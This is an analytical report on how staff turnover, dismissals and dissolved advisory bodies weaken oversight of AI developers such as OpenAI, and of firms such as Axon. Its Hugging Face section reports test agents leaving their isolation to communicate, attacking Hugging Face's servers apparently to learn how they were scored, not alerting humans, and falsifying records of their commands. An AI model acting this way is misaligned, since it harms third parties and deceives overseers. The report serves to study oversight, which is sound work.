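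Gizmodo's generous reading of Heidecke's exit is that a young industry keeps having to move its safety checks as it learns how to build its products. Its less generous reading is that the company is cutting safety procedures to release products faster, though Gizmodo finds no direct evidence of this. The reorganization came before Heidecke's exit, so the exit can't have caused it. Jain's experience made a smooth transfer more likely, but a quick handover from someone with five years at the company could still have lost some knowledge.

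Other safety leaders left besides Heidecke. Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent personnel changes mainly to strategy. One of its sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. But the article is mostly about commercial executives, and it's unclear whether the source had the safety leaders in mind.

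Whatever the reasons, these exits resemble the dispersal of a group more than ordinary turnover. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which protections a model needed. Heidecke was responsible for many of the tests behind those decisions. In June 2026 a newcomer could have asked either of them why OpenAI had accepted a safeguard in 2025, but not in August, after both had left.

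The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and objected that no single team now held "the whole picture", although nobody appeared to have lost a job. A day later the article carried a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

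Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". His defense suggests that something had happened to the team, though it fits OpenAI's claim that the work continued. The article also quotes a source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company wasn't focused enough.

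Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a team. Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement. If the leaders for the other two areas reported to Jain rather than Scandinaro, the job Scandinaro was hired for no longer existed in its original form, even if OpenAI kept the team's name. The company had also announced in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. Either it had since reunited them or the team had been loosely organized for more than a year.

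Whether someone still does the work matters more for oversight, and there is some good evidence that OpenAI does. Its three areas are the same three that its Preparedness Framework covers, so someone was responsible for each tracked risk. About a month after the reported break-up, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber risk, which it would be unlikely to do if it had stopped assessing catastrophic risks.

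This evidence covers cybersecurity, where the company was under intense outside pressure and had been testing Astra since before the change. It is weak evidence about biological risk. It also can't show whether anyone considers the three areas together, for instance by asking whether a model that speeds up AI research could also speed up the discovery of software flaws. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could do that, but a group that receives three separate reports has to come up with the question on its own.

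### How many safety staff leave

The most widely quoted figure for turnover among OpenAI's safety staff comes from Kokotajlo. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left by August 2024. That is a loss of about 47%, although Obsolete later reported it as "more than half".

Kokotajlo had left the company in April, so he was counting partly from outside, and his total depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. He also counted only departures from an existing group, without adding new hires. Still, the number is unlikely to be far off. Goldman names ten people who had left, and including Kokotajlo himself accounts for 11 of the implied 14 departures. OpenAI responded by praising its safety record and did not give a different count.

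This is difficult to compare with turnover among AI researchers in general, because the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that Murati founded, lost four of its cofounders in a year. These examples show that top researchers often change companies, but not what share of them do.

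Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage wrote with colleagues. Of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI at the time, only five were still there in October 2024, though some people may be counted more than once. Tech Brew reports that half of the founding members of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left by February 2026.

| Group | Who counted | Still there | Equivalent yearly loss |
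|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI safety staff, early 2024 to August 2024 | Kokotajlo | 16 of about 30 | about 60% |
| Company leaders on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, May 2024 to April 2025 | Obsolete | 2 of 5 in the same or similar jobs | about 60% |
| OpenAI authors of four papers, 2019–2020 to October 2024 | Obsolete | 5 of 29 | about 30% |
| xAI's founders, 2023 to February 2026 | Tech Brew | half | a little over 20% |

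The last column assumes that people left at a constant rate. On these figures, safety staff left about twice as fast as the broader groups, but the comparison is skewed in the broader groups' favor because the two safety counts cover OpenAI's most turbulent year, while the others average good years with bad ones. Counting only the worst eight months for xAI's founders would also give an alarming rate. The second row also includes people who only changed jobs within the company.

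The bylines of the four papers show how a group can leave all at once. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote one paper, left to start Anthropic. A steady loss of 30% a year would have given successors some time to learn from those who remained, but their joint departure did not.

News coverage can also exaggerate how many safety staff leave. Tech Brew wrote that key people responsible for AI safety were leaving over ethical concerns during one week in February 2026. Of the four people it listed as resigning, only Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led safety work. Two were xAI cofounders who posted friendly farewells, and the fourth, OpenAI research scientist Zoë Hitzig, objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

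Some people who leave later return. Weng, who preceded Heidecke as head of safety systems, cofounded Thinking Machines and then agreed to rejoin OpenAI in 2026, according to Axios, citing The Information. But she was returning to work on AI that helps improve AI, so OpenAI regained someone who could answer questions about past work, but not necessarily a reviewer.

### Teams at other companies

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. Because the earlier cut had already removed most of the team, the final layoffs seem to follow from a decision managers had already made. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, but the ethics and society team had helped product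 teams apply them. That skill is hard to write down, so Microsoft could lose much of it even if it kept every rule.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. This transfer raises the same doubt about independence as OpenAI's merger of safety with research.

Google's Ethical AI team lost both of its leaders, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Gebru says that Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. The team continued under new management, so an organization chart would still show the team but not the loss of two leaders with unusual standing among outside researchers.

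Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was far more stable. Its leaders wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Growth has a drawback too, as it did among the cod cutters. Even if nobody had left, nearly half the team had been there for less than two years. But the veterans were still available to teach the newcomers, which was not the case for OpenAI's dissolved teams.

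The turnover on record at xAI is among its founders. Musk implied that he chose to push out the latest two. Their departure is little evidence about the company's oversight, since neither was known for reviewing releases. None of the three readings can be tested without a record of what xAI's safety staff did before and after the two left.

Anthropic has lost individual safety researchers, including Sharma, but none of those exits came with news that it was disbanding a team. It also gained Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI, though Schulman left for Thinking Machines after about six months. People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI, as Scandinaro did. A departure that weakens oversight at one company may strengthen it at another, though someone who moves can bring only general skills and can't lawfully share details of a former employer's tests.

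This kind of movement depends on why people change companies. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that new recruits may come for the money and not the mission. If they do, Anthropic could keep its teams intact and still become less willing to delay a release, because reviewers worried about safety would make up a smaller share of the staff.

### Paul Christiano and the board committee

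The clearest sign of stronger oversight at OpenAI came in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

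The reports of his appointment are correct except about his role on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. According to the foundation's announcement, he is a full member of its own board and its safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

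The committee had been gaining independence for some time. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, less than two weeks after Superalignment ended, its members included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine. By that September, Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. Christiano added technical knowledge and a willingness to disagree in public.

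Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three years, though he stressed that these estimates were subjective and unstable. When he joined the board, he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they could verify.

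By that standard, the appointment isn't yet evidence of better oversight. OpenAI had made its decision on Astra before Christiano arrived. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that carried TechCrunch's report, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, so outsiders couldn't tell how the committee had responded to them. Christiano had also been away from OpenAI for five years. He knew its early alignment research firsthand, but he would have to learn from others why it had made its more recent safety decisions, and several people who could have told him had left that summer.

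His appointment also limited his government work. The OpenAI Foundation noted that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. As a result, one of the few public bodies that test frontier models could no longer use an experienced evaluator to test any company's models.

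## How red teams and outside evaluators lose past findings and contacts

A red team produces findings, each describing a particular way a system fails. Someone reports the failure, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and someone tests again to see whether the change worked. Different people may handle these steps months apart, so a finding can get lost even if they document every step. Outside evaluators are even more vulnerable to such losses, because much of what they know about a company comes from a few of its employees, who may leave too.

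### From discovery to retest

Suppose a tester fails forty times before getting a model to give dangerous help that it should refuse. The transcript of the successful attempt shows what the tester typed and how the model answered, but not the earlier failures, the hunch behind the attempt that worked, or whether the tester thinks this is an isolated slip or part of a wider weakness. If the tester then leaves, colleagues may repeat the failed attempts and may not know what kind of problem the transcript shows.

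A written report preserves details such as the steps to reproduce the failure and a severity rating, but somebody still has to persuade busy engineers to act on it. The person who found the failure can answer their questions and object if a manager lowers the rating. Once that person has left, the engineers have only the report to go on, and they may leave a finding that looks minor on paper at the bottom of the list.

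US military experience suggests that even written findings get neglected. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general followed up on weaknesses that the department's cyber red teams had found in its networks and systems. Units had not consistently fixed them or entered the unfixed ones in their formal repair plans. The red teams had already reported these weaknesses, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Someone also has to keep checking what was done about each finding.

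When engineers act on a report, they can block the specific examples in it or correct the cause. The person who found the problem is often the best judge of which they have done. People can also forget the reason for a fix. An engineer may later remove a filter that slows the product and never seems to catch anything, unless someone remembers the failure it was meant to prevent.

To retest a weakness, testers rerun the examples that used to exploit it and try to find new ones. A newcomer can rerun the old examples from a file, but finding new ones requires some of the original finder's understanding of the weakness.

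### What saved test cases can preserve

A good saved test case contains the input, the model version, the settings and the result that would count as a failure. A team can run it on every release for years without having met the person who wrote it. The car suppliers' records similarly showed that knowledge built into technology outlasts knowledge in people.

A model may respond differently each time it gets the same input, so a single retest will probably miss an attack that works one time in ten, even if nobody has fixed anything. If an attack works with probability p, a retest of n independent tries will miss it with probability (1−p)^n.

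| How often the attack works | Missed in 1 try | Missed in 10 tries | Missed in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | almost never |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The person who finds an attack usually has a rough sense of how often it works. If the test file contains only one successful transcript, a successor may try the attack a few times, see it fail each time and close the case.

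Saved cases also become poor evidence once engineers have used them to build the fix, because a model can learn to refuse those inputs and keep the underlying weakness, so the retest needs new variants. If 20 new variants all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 variants, all of which must fail. These figures also assume that the variants resemble what a real attacker would try, which again depends on the finder's judgment.

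When outside teams test a model, the developer may receive their conclusions without gaining the skill that produced them. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4 and lets outside teams use their own methods. The version tested may also differ from the one released. To repeat a test properly, the developer may need the same outside team, with the same people still on it.

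It is unknown how often AI companies lose findings in these ways. There seem to be no published studies that follow an AI red team's findings through a change of staff, and no company figures on how many fixed failures come back. An AI company could study this using its own files by checking, for each finding, whether the person who found it was still there at the retest and whether the failure later returned. It would have to compare findings of similar age and severity, because findings by people who have left will tend to be older.

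### The Hugging Face investigation

The best public record of how outside evaluators build up knowledge of an AI failure comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored.

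Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried to. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

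The investigators' understanding changed substantially as they got more data. On the first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and received about 200 more after asking for a broader set. They didn't receive the full set of 1.2 million message-board entries until late on the last day. After the second visit, they warned OpenAI that their transcripts covered a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back. On the third visit, they worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

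Some early conclusions were wrong. The investigators had taken a recurring word in the messages for the name of a project phase, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Their first scan for deception had missed that some agents were falsifying the record of the commands they ran. Follow-up work on the third visit found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. That count was too low, because the new scan missed a case the investigators already knew about. If they had moved to other jobs after the second visit, their successors would have inherited these errors in a long, careful draft that they had no reason to doubt.

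METR's investigators also forgot some of their own work. Their list of scans from the first visit includes "some other sweeps we no longer recall", even though they had run the scans less than four weeks before publication and none of them had left the project. The lapse is understandable because the work was hurried and much of it was done by AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Red teams working against a launch date are often just as hurried.

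Future investigators can't easily repeat the work because OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers lost access to it, and METR could not query it either. Anyone studying whether the model would have behaved the same way under different conditions can rely only on the saved transcripts and the people who studied them. The public report is also less complete than the private one. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI cited intellectual property and limited the published version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

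### Why evaluators need particular employees

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so it had to know what data existed in order to request it. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how colleagues had selected the transcripts. This mattered because an early set came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and an evaluator who took it for a complete record would have drawn the wrong conclusions about how the agents spent their time.

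Employees can also mention things that nobody asked about. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. Those earlier events were outside the agreed scope, but knowing about them makes the July event look less like a freak occurrence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

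An employee who has worked with an evaluator before is more useful to that evaluator than a stranger in the same job. The employee knows how the evaluator will use a frank answer and what they can say without getting into trouble. A replacement may have the same permissions but give only cautious answers for the first few months.

Outside evaluators' need for good relations with companies can influence their reports. METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says in its summary that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from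 removals noted in the report.

In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that a red team can fail because the bureaucracy captures it or because it is too far from decision makers for anyone to listen. Rotating members reduces the first risk because new members owe their hosts less, but it increases the second because they have fewer contacts. The board relied on expert judgment, not measurements, so its warning doesn't establish how long an AI company should keep someone on a red team.

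METR was open about the pressure it felt, which offers some protection against capture because readers can take that pressure into account. It would be more worrying if an evaluator had worked with the same few people for so long that it no longer noticed any pressure.

### Staff changes after the report

METR published its report on 26 August. About five weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact, Tomek Korbak. By Korbak's account in Forlini, he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. An exit like that leaves no time for a handover. Korbak would have been a natural person to ask which datasets OpenAI had considered sharing and why METR had not received some of them at first. The answers may be in messages, but his successor would have to know to look for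 them.

The dispute also involved METR's side of the relationship. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, was the outsider in the disputed Signal chats. Korbak's successor has a reason to keep conversations with METR formal, whoever is right about those chats.

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope", as Forlini quotes from their letter. The work did not end, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside groups whose staff will assess the company from within.

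The fear of limited access has more support. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the program and its choice of partners but concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise.

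No public information links these limits to the dismissals. A company that had just had a security scare and was letting in four outside groups at once might have set similar rules anyway. METR's August visits also came with restrictions.

Lists of approved contacts make evaluators more vulnerable to turnover. Suppose an evaluator has five approved contacts for four months, and people in such jobs leave or move at a rate of 30% a year. The chance of losing at least one contact in that time is about 45%. An ordinary colleague would ask around for someone else who knew the answer, but an evaluator may have to request approval for a new contact without knowing who that should be. An employee who notices the gap can't step in informally.

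The embedded assessment pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. A short stay lowers the chance that a contact leaves partway through, but it also gives assessors less time to find the people who know most. If both sides have new staff at the next assessment, they will have to start again.

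Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce has described the conditions for its own staff. Future assessors will at least be able to see what their predecessors could not examine, which is useful because people tend to forget the limits of an old test sooner than its result.

### Turnover at government institutes

Government evaluators can also lose their leaders for political reasons. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after about a year. That June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness.

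The work with OpenAI survived both changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Turnover is unlikely to do damage when a flaw is fixed that quickly, but it is more of a danger for weaknesses that take months to correct or that reappear in a later model.

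Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It too kept its access, and it contributed tests to OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In both countries the testing arrangements were made with the institution, so they continued when its director or name changed. But some of the knowledge behind the tests is held by individuals such as Jasmine Wang, who left the British institute for OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who is recused from CAISI's evaluations.

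These cases show that the agreements are fairly robust, but they include little information about the testers. A change of director is easy to date, but it would be more useful to know how many of the people who tested one model were still there for the next, and whether the new testers could see their predecessors' failed attempts as well as the final reports. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether turnover has made either institute's tests worse.

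Movement of staff between evaluators and developers can help oversight as well as harm it. Someone who has worked on both sides knows what each can reasonably ask for and may still have friends at the other. Such moves also create conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. If OpenAI had not dismissed Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, Apollo's assessors would have had a former colleague inside the company when they arrived in November. That might have made their work easier but their independence harder to defend.

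## External advisory bodies that were dissolved, replaced or stopped meeting

An external advisory body usually has only part-time members and a sponsor, the company or government that set it up. If the sponsor loses interest, the members have nobody to advise, however much they know about the sponsor's past decisions. An evaluator such as METR has its own staff and can still test other companies' models if one company stops cooperating.

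These bodies have ended in five ways:

- The sponsor closes the body while its members are still willing to serve.
- Most of the members resign together, and the body collapses.
- A larger organization absorbs the body or the unit it advised.
- The members' terms run out, and the sponsor neither renews them nor appoints anyone else.
- The body goes dormant. It formally exists, but it no longer meets or reports, and nobody consults it.

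| Body | Founded | Ended | Kind of ending and trigger | Records | Functions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board promised to DeepMind | Promised in 2014 | No announced end | Unclear, perhaps absorbed | None public | A review council of Google executives |
| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers | 2016 | 2018 | Absorbed: Google took over the health unit | Two annual reports | No direct successor |
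| Axon's AI ethics board | April 2018 | June 2022 | Mass resignation over Taser drones | Missing from Axon's site in 2023; some copies elsewhere | A council led by an Axon executive |
| Advisory board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | September 2023 | Not renewed when all terms ended | Minutes online, marked as withdrawn | A pool of experts |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | March 2019 | April 2019 | Closed after a staff protest | None, as it never met | No direct successor |
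| US National AI Advisory Committee | April 2022 | Still exists on paper | Apparently dormant since a change of government | Reports archived; minutes on request | Unclear |
| US Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board | April 2024 | March 2025 | Closed after a change of government | Exempt from the law on open advisory meetings | No successor named |

### Closures by Google and the US government

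Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) lasted little more than a week. Google announced it in March 2019 to advise on the ethics of technologies such as AI. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that the council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reports that nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google then closed it before its first meeting.

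Google's council failed before it had made any decisions, so no knowledge of past decisions was lost. Its failure is evidence about how sponsors choose members, not about turnover. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, told MIT Technology Review that Google had made a huge mistake by not telling the members whom they would be working with. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could have changed the direction of research. Members who meet so rarely would also take years to learn how their sponsor makes decisions.

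The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed its AI Safety and Security Board after less than a year. President Biden had called for the board in an executive order. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) provided for up to 35 members to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Members had two-year terms but served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", who also chaired the board. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* reported plans for a first meeting in early May 2024 and quarterly meetings after that.

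On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary ended every membership on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The board had no members from then until DHS abolished it and seven other bodies, effective 7 March, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

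Officials gave several reasons. The January memo cited the misuse of resources and a focus on national security. A spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* accused advisory committees of pushing agendas that undermined the department's mission. In March the department cited an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. None of these reasons was specific to the AI board or about the quality of its advice. The board's members had served about nine months of their two-year terms, so ordinary turnover had barely begun.

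A mass dismissal can also interrupt work before anyone has documented it. The dismissals at DHS included every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was still investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies. A successor body could have requested the files, but everyone who had been weighing the evidence left on the same day.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board, which began in 2018, could only advise, but it influenced the company for several years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data.

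In the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board considered a small trial in which police would use Taser-armed drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial and started writing a public report. On 2 June, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far broader plan to install such drones in schools and other public places. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine members resigned four days after the announcement.

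Accounts differ on the size of the Axon AI Ethics Board and how many members left. Fortune (2022) and The Markup both report nine of twelve, while Schuett and colleagues give nine of eleven. The Associated Press counted eight, Friedman and seven others. Nine of twelve is almost certainly right, because the statement has nine signatures and twelve people had voted a few weeks before. The figure of eleven probably comes from an earlier period, since a report by the board describes eleven members, and Schuett and colleagues took their figure from the board's first report, in 2019. Axon later appointed three new members, according to Brody's *Axon Names Dr. Wael Abd-Almageed to AI Ethics Board; Jeff Kunins Quoted*.

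The vote also helps explain why they left. Only eight members had opposed the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. That member could accept a limited test of the drones, but not the company announcing a much bigger plan without asking the board. Wael Abd-Almageed, one of the later appointees, also resigned, as did Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI's AGI Readiness team two years later. The board still acted together after adding new members, which makes it hard to argue that turnover had weakened it.

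The resignations had some effect. Axon paused the drone program, and in January 2023 the former members published a report with recommendations on accuracy, safety and local approval. But the members could threaten to resign only once, which is consistent with Hirschman's argument about exit. By April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term possibility, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker.

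Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it, whereas the old board had an outside chair. Its remit is also narrower. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council evaluates a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising it on armed drones.

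The old board's public reports and recommendations appear to have been no longer on Axon's website by September 2023. Some copies survive at the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school that Friedman founded. The center had provided the board with staff, done research for it and drafted its reports. If Axon employees had done that work, the company might have held the only full set of records.

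In 2019 Axon's old advisory board concluded that facial recognition was too unreliable to justify using on body cameras. In December 2025, according to the Associated Press, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could detect about 7,000 people on watch lists. Smith, who ran Axon both times, knew of the board's conclusion but argued that the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations so that others could check them. The old board might have obtained those results before the trial and given the public its opinion of them, though Axon could still have gone ahead.

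### Bodies that sponsors absorbed or let lapse

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never published a list of members, so outsiders couldn't tell who was on the board, when it met or whether it changed any decision. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had failed in a long effort to gain more independence and that a council of senior Google executives would review its work. The council may have taken over the ethics board's role, but the board worked in secret and may have stopped meeting years earlier.

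From 2016, DeepMind Health, which built software for British hospitals, had a panel of unpaid independent reviewers who could examine its work and publish their findings. They produced reports in 2017 and 2018. The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would move the unit into Google Health. The company said the panel suited a British business but not a global one. The reports remained public, but Google Health had no panel that could explain them or ask whether anyone had acted on them.

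The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), founded in 2018, was supposed to become more independent. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* describes early plans to give it legal powers to scrutinize how public bodies used algorithms. Ministers never granted these powers, and in 2023 they brought the center fully inside a government department. Its advisory board closed that September.

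The government and the board's members described the closure differently. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Camrose (2023) said that the members had fixed terms ending that month. One member told The Record anonymously that they had assumed the board would continue, until officials told them otherwise around August. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. The government's farewell post, CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), states that the terms had ended but also includes a member's reference to "the disbanding of the Advisory Board". Both descriptions are fair, because the terms did run out and the government chose not to fill the seats. Since all the terms ended together, it could close the board without dismissing anyone. With staggered terms, it would have had to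 let the board shrink in stages or remove the remaining members.

The government replaced the board with a pool of experts whom officials could consult on particular projects. Former members could take part, so the department kept access to some of their knowledge. But officials who consult experts one at a time choose both the expert and the question, whereas the old board could raise matters of its own. At its last meeting, according to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023), members objected to the unclear use of "safety" in plans for the government's AI Safety Summit and worried that the summit would take staff away from work on making government algorithms more transparent. A pool of experts is less likely to raise such objections, and without joint meetings there are no minutes to record them.

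### A committee that exists mainly on paper

An agency can't abolish the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) on its own, because Congress required it by law. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members, who advise the president on subjects such as AI research, jobs and legal rights. The committee met often at first. An older government page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 22 meetings by September 2024, less than two and a half years after the committee began. According to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the committee approved a draft report on 28 January 2025 with ten priorities for the new Trump administration.

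No later meeting is known. *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page that NIST, the US standards agency, updated in July 2026, listed no upcoming meetings, and readers had to write in for the names of current members. The committee appears dormant, but NIST was still inviting nominations and had added a line about advising on the administration's AI Action Plan. Because the plan dates from July 2025, NIST must have added that line after the committee's apparent last meeting.

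A dormant body may mislead outsiders more than a closed one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed NAIAC among ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. The auditors worked largely from laws, orders, charters and websites, so the list is good evidence that NAIAC existed but weak evidence that it was active. A new report to Congress would be better evidence of activity. The statute, in the text on govinfo, requires NAIAC to send its findings to many congressional committees, whose members could ask why they had received nothing.

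The committee's published work is still available. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) links to archived copies, dated the day after Trump took office, on sites that NIST doesn't run. Agendas and minutes are available only on request, so a new member could read what the committee recommended but would have to ask for the records that might explain why it rejected other ideas.

### How structure, appointments and money affect survival

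Schuett and colleagues compare internal and external ethics boards. Senior management can disband an internal board at any time. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that allows it to make binding decisions. The company could still ignore those decisions, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

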